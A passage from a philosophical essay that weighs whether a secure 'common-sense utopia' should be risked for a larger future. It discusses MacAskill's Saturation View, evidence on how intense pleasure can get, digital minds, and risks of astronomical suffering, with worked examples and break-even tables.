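Here f turns welfare into intensity, and by default f(u) = u. The distance between two types is d, and R is how far an experience reaches, which can increase with its welfare up to a limit. The function κ falls from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach. Negative intensity, I⁻(s), works the same way for suffering. The value of the world is

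V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

The function φ is concave and rises from 0 towards 1. C(s) is the most value point s can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region. Because C has a finite total, V is bounded above and below.

MacAskill adds two requirements. The first is that copies of one type, no matter how many exist, must leave at least some fixed part of the landscape uncovered. The second is that the best world with only barely positive experiences must be worse than the best world whose experiences are all above that level.

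In his toy version, the landscape is a three-by-three grid. The centre cell holds experiences with welfare close to zero, which add intensity only to that cell. The other eight cells hold experiences with higher or strongly negative welfare, which spread their welfare equally over their own cell and all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. A cell with intensity x scores x/(x + 1).

Suppose one corner type has a total welfare of 8 and the type next to it, on the edge, has 6. The corner type gives 2 to each of four cells, and the edge type gives 1 to each of six. The four cells that receive from both have an intensity of 3 and score 0.75 each, and the other two have an intensity of 1 and score 0.5 each. The total is 4. An experience with welfare −4 in another corner gives four cells a negative intensity of 1, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2 and leaves the world with a value of 2.

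In this toy world, copies of a single type can light at most six of the nine cells, so their value never reaches 6. A total welfare of 20 spread evenly over the eight outer types scores just over 6, so a small varied population is better than any number of copies.

### Copies and novelty in the standard gamble

We can apply the theory to the standard gamble by treating the whole range of experiences in common-sense utopia as one type with an intensity of 4. On the curve x/(x + 1), the result for copies is the same as under the cap on total wellbeing. Common-sense utopia scores 0.8, and twenty copies of it are together worth only 1.23 times as much, so we should refuse the gamble. But if the larger future contains twenty types that don't overlap, each with an intensity of 4, it is worth 20 times as much as common-sense utopia, and the gamble is worth twice as much as the sure thing.

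Most large futures would be somewhere in between. The table keeps the population at 20 times that of common-sense utopia and varies the number of types that share it:

| Types in the 20-fold future | Value, in common-sense utopias | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 81% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 41% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 17% |
| 9 | 10.1 | 9.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 5% |

With these numbers, someone who values variety should take the standard gamble only if the larger future has about nine times the variety of the smaller one. They should refuse to gamble for copies, but may take large risks for new kinds of life.

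This assumes that the novelty is available only through the gamble. Suppose the secure civilisation could spread its existing population over the same twenty types. Each type would have an intensity of 0.2 and score 0.167, for a total of 3.3, about four times what common-sense utopia scored before. The larger future would be only 4.8 times as good as the secure one, so the gamble would be worth taking only if its chance of success were above 21%. With five billion years ahead of it, the secure civilisation would have plenty of time to try this before gambling.

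The figures also rest on the assumption that additional similar lives start to add less value at the scale of a single solar system, whereas MacAskill's suggestions imply a much larger scale. He thinks value should rise almost in proportion to the number of near-duplicates until there are a great many of them. One curve he considers as an example reaches half its limit only after about 10^36 replicas. Twenty common-sense utopias contain about 10^20 lives. If each second of a century-long life counts as one experience, that makes about 3 × 10^29 experiences, which is far below the half-way point even if all of them were identical. On a curve like that, twenty copies are worth almost exactly twenty times as much as one, so we should accept the standard gamble even when the prize is only copies.

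### What the limit achieves

The Saturation View avoids fanaticism in the strict sense because it puts an upper limit on value. If a secure future is worth V(B) and the limit is Vmax, no prize can justify staking that future on a chance below V(B)/Vmax. Forethought's draft applies this to a sequence of trades, the first of which swaps a sure thing for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. Repeating the trade 50,000 times leaves almost no chance of success. Each trade looks attractive, so stopping at any point seems arbitrary. MacAskill answers that we should stop when the only way to get ten times as much welfare is to add near-duplicates of what already exists in abundance.

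That point may be a long way off. MacAskill suspects that approaching the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He adds in his replies that even a joyful and very diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were human in origin and inspiration. Suppose common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the maximum value in a millionth of the landscape. A future that achieved the maximum across the whole landscape would be up to 1.25 million times as good, and under the theory it would be worth risking utopia for any chance of that future above about one in 1.25 million. Much of the extra value would come from nonhuman minds, so a defender of the culture condition could reasonably refuse the trade.

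The theory also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, at least in its usual form. In the toy version, a large population that enjoys all eight of the better types can get arbitrarily close to a value of 9. Barely positive experiences can light only the centre cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are. The usual argument for the Repugnant Conclusion first adds people whose lives are barely worth living, then makes everyone equal at a slightly higher average. MacAskill accepts such steps only when they leave the types of experience unchanged, and no world of barely positive experiences can contain all the types that the good world has.

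Lammens called this restriction an ad hoc patch, since barely positive lives might be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill defends it by arguing that the landscape is supposed to capture the variety worth having, so our judgement about the Repugnant Conclusion can help shape it. He also argues that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, have no barely pleasant form. But a life can contain ecstasy and agony that almost cancel out, and enough lives like that could cover the whole landscape. If experiences are the basic units, as MacAskill prefers, the theory ranks a vast population of such lives above a smaller one of excellent lives, a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that he doesn't find repugnant.

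In an infinite universe, total wellbeing may be infinite or undefined, but the Saturation View still assigns every world a finite value. On this view, if the universe already contains infinitely many copies of one happy life, adding a finite number of very different happy lives makes it better. But if every type of life already occurs infinitely often, each type already contributes its maximum value, and nothing we do can add more. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe.

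His preferred solution is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. One more happy life then makes the world better by an infinitely small amount, which can break ties. But on the curve x/(x + 1), twenty utopias add almost exactly twenty times the infinitely small value that one adds. Infinite repetition elsewhere would therefore bring back the linear view's answer that we should accept the gamble, even if the extra utopias were copies.

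### Distant lives and small novelties

Like other bounded views, the Saturation View makes the value of what we do depend on lives that we can't affect. MacAskill argues that the dependence is milder here, because only similar lives affect each other's value. If two populations have no similar lives, their values add up, so prehistoric fish and very strange aliens would make no difference to the value of human lives. He also thinks that if trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed, it would be natural to take this into account before creating another.

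Tobias Häberli replied on the forum that the problem remains once the numbers are large. If enough similar people live elsewhere, another deep, meaningful and happy life adds almost nothing, and we probably can't find out whether such people exist. MacAskill can say that such cases are rare, but Häberli pointed out that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on enormous populations, so MacAskill can't dismiss large numbers when they count against his own theory.

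The effect on the standard gamble can be drastic. Suppose aliens already have 100 utopias of the same type as ours, giving that type an intensity of 400. Common-sense utopia would raise this to 404 and add only about 0.000025 to the value of the universe, while a future with nineteen new types, each at an intensity of 4, would add about 15. We should then risk extinction for the new types if the chance of success is above roughly one in 600,000. Finding out that the universe is full of people like us would be a strong reason to gamble with our survival, which is hard to accept.

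A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a more everyday example. If nobody had ever eaten an M&M or anything like it, one person's first taste could be worth more than perfect bliss for any number of people whose kind of bliss was already common. The model gives the same result. A pleasure with an intensity of 0.001 in a dark region adds 1/1,001. A region whose intensity is already above 1,000 has less than that left to gain, however many blissful people we add. With a slower curve, reaching this point would take far more bliss, but it would still happen eventually.

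MacAskill limits how far novelty can distort ordinary choices. He prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives, and a major reason is that counting lives could make it better to give a small benefit to an eccentric than a larger one to someone worse off whose life is more typical. When a commenter named Vitalik worried that the theory would favour creating one tycoon in a world of equals, MacAskill answered that greater welfare alone doesn't change an experience's type. The tycoon would add variety only by living differently.

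### Very bad worlds

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory is how it treats very bad worlds. If suffering adds up without limit while happiness levels off, preventing a tiny chance of enough suffering takes priority over any good future. The theory would then be fanatical about avoiding harm, even though avoiding fanaticism was one of its main attractions.

If the badness of suffering levels off too, adding more of a familiar kind barely matters once enough of it exists. Adding an enormous amount of such suffering along with a single barely positive life could then be an improvement. MacAskill calls this problem "cheap suffering". As Häberli noted, the fact that others have already suffered in the same way doesn't make torture any less bad for the victim. Setting the lower limit on value much further from zero than the upper one would make such cases rarer but wouldn't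 rule them out.

Other theories with a lower limit have much the same problem. In MacAskill's example, you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or choose an option that creates one barely positive life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the non-empty universe already contains enough suffering, any theory that limits how bad things can get and ranks options by expected value favours creating the lives. MacAskill concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, accept choices like this one, or stop ranking options by expected value.

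### Who draws the map

In the model of the standard gamble, the break-even probability is 81% if twenty utopias are all of one type and 5% if each is of a different type. The answer therefore depends heavily on how different two civilisations must be to count as different types. MacAskill doesn't offer a measure of this, though he leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could supply one. For now he treats the landscape as mathematical structure, chosen because it gives plausible results.

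Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who fits the map to their own intuitions will get back the results they wanted. This makes it seriously difficult to settle the gamble with the theory, since someone can justify refusing by drawing a coarse map on which all utopias look alike, or accepting by drawing a finer one. A reader of Forethought's newsletter saw a similar problem for single lives. On a coarse map, copies of one life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art might cover almost everything important. On a very fine map, every eccentric variation adds something, and we end up collecting permutations.

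Cosmos Institute also thinks MacAskill misunderstands why variety matters. Wilhelm von Humboldt held that people need a variety of situations to develop their powers. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit everyone, so a free society learns through "experiments in living". On this account, variety is a source of value, which free people produce as they work out what is worth caring about. MacAskill agrees that variety helps people to explore and learn, but he thinks Homogeneity is worse even without those benefits.

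If Humboldt and Mill give the whole explanation, the case for risking a good future to get new kinds of life is much weaker. Common-sense utopia already has freedom and a wide range of cultures, so its people can keep experimenting for billions of years, while extinction would end every experiment. But freedom may not be enough to preserve variety. MacAskill points out that people who each seek the best possible life might all settle on the same one, even if they would all prefer a more varied world. He suggests that variety could then be a moral public good, which people would secure by agreeing to explore different ways of living.

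## Ecstasy: how much better the best experiences could be

A future can be more valuable than common-sense utopia because its experiences are better, even if it is no larger or more varied. Suppose it stays within one solar system and has no more people than common-sense utopia, but gets k times as much value from the same resources. It is then worth k common-sense utopias, so its break-even probability is 1/k. If the chance of success is 10%, with extinction otherwise, people should take the gamble when k is above 10.

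How far extra happiness raises k depends on the view. A cap on total wellbeing limits the value of intense happiness just as it limits the value of large numbers. On the capped curve x/(x + 0.25), where common-sense utopia scores 0.8, even a thousandfold increase in happiness justifies very little risk:

| Happiness, relative to common-sense utopia | Break-even probability on a linear view | Break-even probability on the capped curve |
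|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 90% |
| 10 times | 10% | 82% |
| 100 times | 1% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 80% |

Variable-value views cap the value of population size but not of average welfare. With the same population in both futures, making everyone a thousand times happier makes the future a thousand times as good. Someone with such a view could therefore refuse a 10% chance of twenty utopias but accept a 1% chance of a single ecstatic one.

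### A thousandfold gap

Forethought uses the name "extremity of the best" for the claim that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests this claim by comparing two groups of ways that future civilisations are likely to use resources, weighted by their probability. The first group contains uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the very best. The second contains uses with positive value that are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the second group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the first group's.

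The word "likely" matters because an arrangement of matter can be rare among all possible ones and still be likely. Almost every possible arrangement is worthless, but as Forethought points out, almost none is a working car either, and General Motors makes cars. Common-sense utopia should also be more efficient than the average of the second group. If it is five times as efficient, a thousandfold gap in Forethought's test makes k only 200.

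Because k measures value per unit of resources, it could be large without any ecstasy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider conscious minds that run on computers. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten such minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life, even if nobody were happier than we are. The state that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy could even be very mild, a point that the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* credits to the philosopher Simon Knutsson. Knutsson also notes that comparisons of energy efficiency leave out the cost of producing the hardware.

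### Evidence for very intense pleasures

Ecstasy makes k large only if some experiences are far more intense than ordinary happiness, and some people report having had such experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that love brought him such ecstasy that he would often have given up everything else in life for "a few hours of this joy". Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described a few seconds of bliss for which one could give up ten years of life.

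Taken literally, Russell's trade implies that an hour of ecstasy was worth nearly 90,000 ordinary hours, if he had forty years left and "a few hours" means four. Trading ten years for five seconds implies a ratio of about 60 million to one. But in *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought suspects that both men were exaggerating, and doubts that either would really have chosen to die a decade earlier for another such experience. Russell was also writing about love, so he may have been expressing how much it mattered to him as well as how it felt.

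Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure the range of human feeling more systematically. They hypothesized that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019, they paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1.75 each to describe the most intense experiences of their lives. They received 110 responses and discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't answering seriously. The other 97 respondents rated their top pleasures from 0 to 10 and said how many times as intense the greatest was as the second greatest. They answered the same questions about pain.

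The median answer was 2, both for pleasure and for pain. Among the 77 people who gave clear answers about pleasure, the middle half answered between 1.5 and 3.5, and the highest answer was 99. Most people gave a bigger ratio than their own 0-to-10 ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze a wide range of intense feelings into the top of the scale, so the distance from 8 to 10 could be at least as large as the distance from 0 to 8.

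A hundredfold range takes between six and seven doublings, and a thousandfold range takes ten. The survey asked only about the step between the top two experiences, which tends to be the largest step in a heavy-tailed distribution (one where extreme values are fairly common). So we can't assume that the steps below it are doublings too. The method also relies on people remembering their feelings accurately and being able to put numbers on them. But the range could be larger than the survey suggests, because Gómez-Emilsson and Percy left out every ratio of 100 or more, and people may never have had the most intense experiences they are capable of.

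Their second test compared the answers with simulations of people who could recall 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. A lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail, fitted the answers better than a normal one. But they first rescaled the simulated and reported ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the fit is evidence about the shape of the distribution but not the size of the gaps.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports a smaller k than its hundredfold range suggests. The range starts from the mildest pleasures, whereas people in common-sense utopia are already "wonderfully happy". If their usual happiness is 20 times as intense as the mildest pleasure, a pleasure 100 times as intense as the mildest is only 5 times as good as their usual happiness. On a linear view, the break-even probability is 20%, so a 10% chance isn't enough.

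### Evidence that pleasure levels off

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, gives some reason to expect a narrower range. In 1834, Ernst Heinrich Weber proposed that our ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on the proportional difference between them. For example, we would probably notice two pounds added to a five-pound dumbbell, but it would be harder to notice them added to a fifty-pound one (Simons Foundation, *Two Neuroscience Laws Governing How We Sense the World Finally United*, 2024). If every just-noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation.

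That last assumption is disputable. In 1957, Stanley Smith Stevens proposed that perceived intensity grows as a power of the stimulus, with an exponent that varies by sense. A stimulus 100 times as strong feels 10 times as intense if the exponent is 1/2, and 10,000 times as intense if it is 2.

Feelings may follow Weber's law as well. Berkovich and Meiran used pictures to induce emotions in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*. They found that people judged the intensity of their feelings less accurately as the feelings became more pleasant (as explained in PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*), but that unpleasant feelings didn't follow the law. In *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber’s Law* (2024), they got the same result when they asked about positive feelings,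 but when they asked about negative feelings, only unpleasantness followed the law.

The second study's participants were undergraduates without depression, and an experiment with pictures is unlikely to produce anything like Russell's ecstasy. The result also changed with the question, so the law may describe how people read their feelings more than how strong the feelings are. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy similarly argue that small increases in pain could make the experience worse even if the sufferer is too overwhelmed to notice them.

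Suppose we notice a change in pleasure only when it is at least 10%. A hundredfold range contains 48 noticeable steps, and a thousandfold range only 72. If each step adds equally to wellbeing, the second range is one and a half times as good as the first, but if wellbeing is proportional to intensity, it is ten times as good. Weber's law is consistent with both. This is awkward for Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, whose proposed thought experiment measures our capacity for pleasure by counting noticeable steps. On that measure, a very wide range of intensities could be a fairly modest range of experience.

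People's choices are another source of evidence. In Forethought's straw polls, people generally said they would refuse a gamble with equal chances of killing them and of letting them live indefinitely in the greatest possible bliss. But their refusal is weak evidence about how intense that bliss could be. Even with only ordinary happiness, an indefinitely long life would contain many times as much happiness as the life they were risking, so they probably weren't comparing total happiness, and perhaps simply didn't want to die.

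Forethought therefore suggests two choices in which nobody risks death. In both, the safe option is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life. In the first choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years with no net wellbeing. In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by no net wellbeing for the rest of the ten years. Forethought thinks the safe option is intuitively better in both cases, or at least that it is unclear which option is better.

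The second choice is more informative because attitudes to risk don't affect it. If value is intensity multiplied by time, anyone who turns down the three days must think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best. But k could still be above a thousand. For example, if your best experiences are 20 times as good as ordinary happiness, and the best possible ones are 100 times as good as those, the best possible experience is 2,000 times as good as ordinary happiness.

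### Different kinds of pleasure

Logarithmic growth and a heavy tail are compatible, because pleasure might level off within each kind of experience while some kinds are vastly better than others. In Forethought's example, the joy of holding your newborn child may be many orders of magnitude greater than the pleasure of eating ice cream, even though holding twins wouldn't double it.

A simple formula can illustrate this. Let the pleasure from an amount x of some kind of experience be

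a × ln(1 + x),

where a depends on the kind. Suppose a is 1 for ice cream and 1,000 for holding a newborn. Going from one baby to two multiplies the pleasure by only 1.58. One baby is still a thousand times as good as one ice cream, and to match it with ice cream alone we would need about 10^301 of them.

If this is how pleasure works, the way to reach a high k is to discover new kinds of experience, because amplifying familiar ones achieves very little. This view would also help explain why evidence from experiments with pictures conflicts with reports of religious or romantic ecstasy. A larger version of Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's survey could test the idea by checking whether people report a bigger gap between their top two experiences when the two are of different kinds.

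### What other minds could feel

Evidence about humans may be a poor guide to the best possible experiences, because natural selection didn't shape us to be happy. Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons to think that engineered minds could do better. The first is that our pleasures evolved to be limited. We enjoy food less when we aren't hungry, and boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures. A mind without these limits could spend nearly all its time in states that we reach only briefly.

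The other reason is that our pleasures may be weak compared with what is possible. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, but no single meal or sexual encounter can increase its offspring by nearly as much. Evolution therefore favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. Engineers wouldn't face this constraint, so they might create minds whose joys are as intense as the worst human torments. Shulman and Bostrom think even greater bliss might be possible.

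Alonso and Schuck-Paim, who study how sentience evolved, add that extreme feelings probably have biological drawbacks too. Sustained pain, for example, can interfere with feeding, reproduction and immunity. Artificial systems need not have these drawbacks. All this suggests that humans fall well short of the best possible experiences, but we can't infer from it whether k is 3 or 3 million.

A related argument starts from the best moments people have already had. They show that life can be at least that good, and we easily underrate them because the memory fades. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and small changes in its chemistry can transform how a person feels. It would be surprising if the best states it can reach were the best possible for any physical system. On this argument, common-sense utopia looks like a tidied-up version of the present. Nick Bostrom imagined great apes deciding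 whether to evolve into humans and listing extra bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right about the bananas, but they would have missed nearly everything that matters about being human.

The argument is persuasive about how much we might be missing, but less persuasive about how valuable it would be. The range of possible minds could be huge and still include none whose lives we would count as a thousand times better, perhaps because human values don't extend that far. The example of the apes and their bananas also fits more than one theory of value, since much of what the apes would have missed, such as science and music, is not simply more intense pleasure.

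Some people deny that experiences can get much better than ordinary contentment. The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain and disturbance are absent. On this view, common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future, so k is barely above 1 and nobody should gamble for bliss. The Center cites a meditator, Roger Thisdell, who reports several kinds of unusually intense bliss but denies that pleasure exists as something positive. Russell and Dostoevsky clearly thought otherwise about their own experiences, and introspection alone probably can't settle the disagreement.

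For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Most doubted that such systems would contribute much to the total welfare of digital minds within ten years of the first digital mind's creation. This is weak evidence about what a civilisation could achieve in five billion years, and the sample probably overrepresented people who think digital minds are important.

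*Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on how extreme the best cases are, whereas *No Easy Eutopia*, published five months earlier, considered a heavy tail likely. Uncertainty about k tends to favour the gamble. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that k is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. If we hold the value of common-sense utopia fixed, the expected value of k is about 102, and the break-even probability is just under 1%. If we instead give 1,000 a 9% chance and 100,000 a 1% chance, the break-even probability falls below 0.1%.

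Forethought warns that this escalates when we are unsure which moral view is right. It seems unreasonable to be a hundred times more confident in a ratio of 1,000 than in one of 100,000, and the same goes for higher ratios, so the most extreme guesses dominate the average. Physics presumably limits how much value a given amount of matter can produce, but nobody knows what that limit is.

### Whether bliss is what matters

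So far, a better experience has mostly meant a more pleasant one. Hedonists fully accept this, so for them, if a universe of happiness machines contains a thousand times as much pleasure as common-sense utopia, it is a thousand times as good, even though the machines know nothing and choose nothing. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* stresses that creating the most pleasure is not the same as creating the most happy lives. The hedonist's best future may therefore not be billions of people enjoying themselves.

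On an objective-list theory, whether the machines are worse than the utopians depends on how pleasure combines with the other goods on the list. Suppose pleasure accounts for only 1% of the value of life in common-sense utopia, and we add all the goods together. A thousandfold increase in pleasure is then worth ten times everything in the original life, so the machines are ten times as good as the utopians even though they lack every other good. To reject the machines, a list theorist has to say that there is a limit to how much pleasure can contribute, or that it counts for little without knowledge and freedom.

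If satisfied desires are what matter, the value of the machines' lives depends on what they want. If they want only to feel bliss, they have everything they want. But a future could also go well on this theory if the beings in it felt nothing. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill pointed out that future beings might lack consciousness but would probably have preferences, so the future looks better to someone who thinks satisfied preferences are what matter. Most of the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that computer systems could have welfare without subjective experience.

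Some desires could also be satisfied with almost no resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. If its satisfaction counts as much as a human's, the best use of resources may be to create as many such minds as possible. Some philosophers would exclude such unreasonable desires, but a mind could instead have versions of ordinary desires that take few resources to satisfy, such as for friendship or achievement in a virtual world.

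Comparing the strength of desires is harder still. If someone creates a being that wants its wonderful life vastly more than we want ours, it may gain vastly more than we do, or it may just measure its desires on a different scale. Choices can't settle which, because they show only how strong a person's desires are relative to that person's other desires. Until we find some way of comparing the strength of desires across minds, k has no definite value on this theory.

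The table compares common-sense utopia with happiness machines that contain a thousand times as much pleasure and none of the other goods:

| Theory of wellbeing | Value of the machines, in common-sense utopias | The costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1,000 | Keeping the utopia loses 99.9% of the value |
| Objective list: pleasure is 1% of the utopia's value, without limit | 10 | Keeping the utopia loses 90% |
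| Objective list: pleasure can never add more than that 1% | 0.01 | Building the machines loses 99% |
| Desire satisfaction | Depends on what the machines want and how we compare desires | Could be either |

In the first row, a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the machines would justify the gamble. In the third, no chance would justify it, because even getting the machines for certain would be far worse than common-sense utopia.

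A future of intense bliss could be filled with people rather than machines like these. They could be free, curious and fond of one another while feeling much happier than any human ever has. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many items on objective lists could reach superhuman levels too, including understanding, moral virtue and perhaps friendship. Forethought doesn't know whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times as good as our enjoyment of a sunset, but a list theorist could still find such a future much better than common-sense utopia. If pleasure is 1% of a utopian life's value and adds up without limit, making it a thousand times as intense while keeping everything else makes the life about 11 times as good, which is just enough to justify risking the utopia for a 10% chance of the better future.

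As with new kinds of life, people in common-sense utopia may not need to gamble for any of this, because they could explore new states of mind with volunteers. There would be limits to how much they could change existing people, since radical changes to our minds might, as Shulman and Bostrom warn, destroy our identities or other things we value about human nature. But if they eventually concluded that hedonism was true, they could still build the happiness machines. If the universe were already filled with machines that lacked knowledge and autonomy, no one could find out that hedonism was the wrong theory.

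## Suffering: what a large future might also contain

A civilisation with room for twenty times as many happy lives also has room for twenty times as many miserable ones, and minds that can feel superhuman bliss might also be able to feel superhuman pain. The standard gamble leaves this out, because its worst outcome is extinction. Suppose we move a probability q from the 90% chance of extinction to a 20-fold civilisation that is as bad as the intended one is good. On a linear view, that outcome is worth −20 common-sense utopias, and the gamble is worth 2 − 20q. The gamble is then no better than common-sense utopia once q reaches 5%, and no better than extinction once q reaches 10%. If suffering counts ten times as heavily as happiness, these figures fall to 0.5% and 1%.

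The main reason to make avoiding astronomical suffering a minimal condition is that a future full of agony is worse than no future, whereas one without freedom, variety or human culture might be worth very little.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. One example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. This event isn't an existential catastrophe, because the future keeps almost all of its potential, but it creates 100 trillion times as many unhappy beings as there have ever been people. If one in ten billion lives were also unhappy in common-sense utopia, it would contain about 500 million unhappy lives over five billion years, or one every ten years.

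People who want a future "without suffering" could mean one with no suffering at all, which even common-sense utopia doesn't offer. They could mean one without astronomical suffering, which sets an absolute limit on misery however many happy people there are. Or they could mean one where the good outweighs the suffering, which allows any amount of misery if there is enough happiness. Most people would probably say that the example with 10^35 happy beings meets the third condition, but it fails the second. Growth makes the second condition harder to meet, because a rate of misery that produces one unhappy life a decade around one star produces an astronomical number across many galaxies.

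### Why expansion might add suffering

Tomasik describes several ways settling space could multiply suffering. Settlers might fill barren planets with wild animals, many of which would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists with the energy of whole stars might simulate evolution, and planners might simulate wars, in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain. Some useful parts of large computer programs might resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer, and Tomasik calls these parts suffering subroutines. The largest source of suffering could be something nobody has thought of yet.

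Expansion could also reduce suffering, for example if humans rescued wild animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, and environmentalists might want to leave them alone. Tomasik also points out that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that used the rest could run vastly more minds than the planet ever held. Unless very few of those minds suffered, total suffering would rise even if the civilisation rescued every animal it found.

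He estimates a probability of about 70% that human or posthuman colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because it leaves out happiness. The future with 10^35 happy beings could easily count as a case in which suffering increases.

The comparison also depends on whether aliens would settle the same region if we didn't. Suppose alien settlement causes one unit of suffering. Human settlement causes half a unit if humane values guide it and one unit if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Human settlement then causes 0.75 units on average, so it reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would settle the region in our absence is above 75%. Tomasik thinks a probability that high is hard to justify.

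The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that even if each route to astronomical suffering is unlikely, the chance of at least one happening can be high. Twenty independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a 33% chance of at least one. The routes probably aren't independent, though, since a civilisation that cared about suffering would try to block all of them.

Conflict is a more troubling possibility, because it could produce suffering even when some of the people involved want to prevent it. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she mistreats animals she would have had no reason to harm if Bob hadn't cared about them.

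### Why others expect little of it

Very few people want suffering for its own sake. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, expects altruistic values to gain influence, and thinks how good a world is depends mostly on how hard people try to make it good. As *Should we expect the future to be good?* reconstructs the argument, people who care about the distant future will shape it more than people who don't, and their values are mostly decent.

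But fanatics can care about the distant future too. In one run of the essay's model, altruists with long horizons start as 1% of the population and spread 1.5 times as fast as everyone else, while fanatics start as 0.2% and spread 1.8 times as fast. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls as the fanatics take over. The essay argues only that we can't be confident fanatics will lack this advantage, not that they will keep it.

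Wealth is another reason for optimism. Forethought suggests that once people can satisfy their own needs, they may spend more on others, and that even a small minority who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well. Today's billionaires, however, give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) sets out the historical case for optimism, which includes longer lives, fewer child deaths from infectious disease and a widening circle of moral concern. (Factory farming is a large exception, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out.) But the paper questions whether such trends tell us much about the next million years, because the accuracy of expert political and economic forecasts falls towards chance within about five years. It argues that if we know nothing about the distant future, good and bad futures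 are equally likely and the expected value is zero. This assumes that a bad future is as bad as a good one of the same size is good. Someone who gives suffering more weight would get a negative expected value from the same even odds.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is less pessimistic than that. If we count extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally, it thinks the future contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, and plausibly quite a bit more, though it rejects some optimists' ratio of a million to one. Whether survival is good in expectation then depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a unit of suffering. If we expect 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, someone who requires 100 would judge survival good, while someone who requires 10,000 would judge it bad.

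### A hell ten times larger

Forethought asks us to imagine common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. We can let this happen, or we can use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times larger. How small must the chance of the larger hell be before we should use the technology?

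If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if its chance of multiplying the victims by ten is below 10%. Forethought finds this answer at least fairly plausible, even though a paradise ten times larger doesn't seem close to ten times better. If badness instead levelled off along the curve x/(x + 0.25), the larger hell would be only 1.22 times as bad, and we should use the technology even if that chance were 80%.

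A linear theorist can turn this into an argument against any cap on good. Another tortured being seems to matter just as much however many others there are, so the linear theorist can ask why another happy being should matter less. One reply is that a tortured being has a complaint, while nobody misses out if a happy being never exists. This resembles what *The asymmetry and the far future* calls the asymmetry, which is neutrality about happy lives but not miserable ones. The reply is awkward for someone with a bounded view, though, because they think the first happy lives do make the world better and so still have to explain why later ones add less.

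Suppose we keep the cap on how good a future can be but put no limit on how bad it can be. Let the cap be 1, common-sense utopia be worth 0.8, and each star devoted to hell be worth −0.8. Hell around all 10^22 reachable stars is then worth −0.8 × 10^22. If survival would otherwise guarantee common-sense utopia, a one in 10^22 chance of this outcome reduces the expected value of survival to zero. That is roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row. If hell filled only one galaxy of half a trillion stars, a chance of one in half a trillion would be enough.

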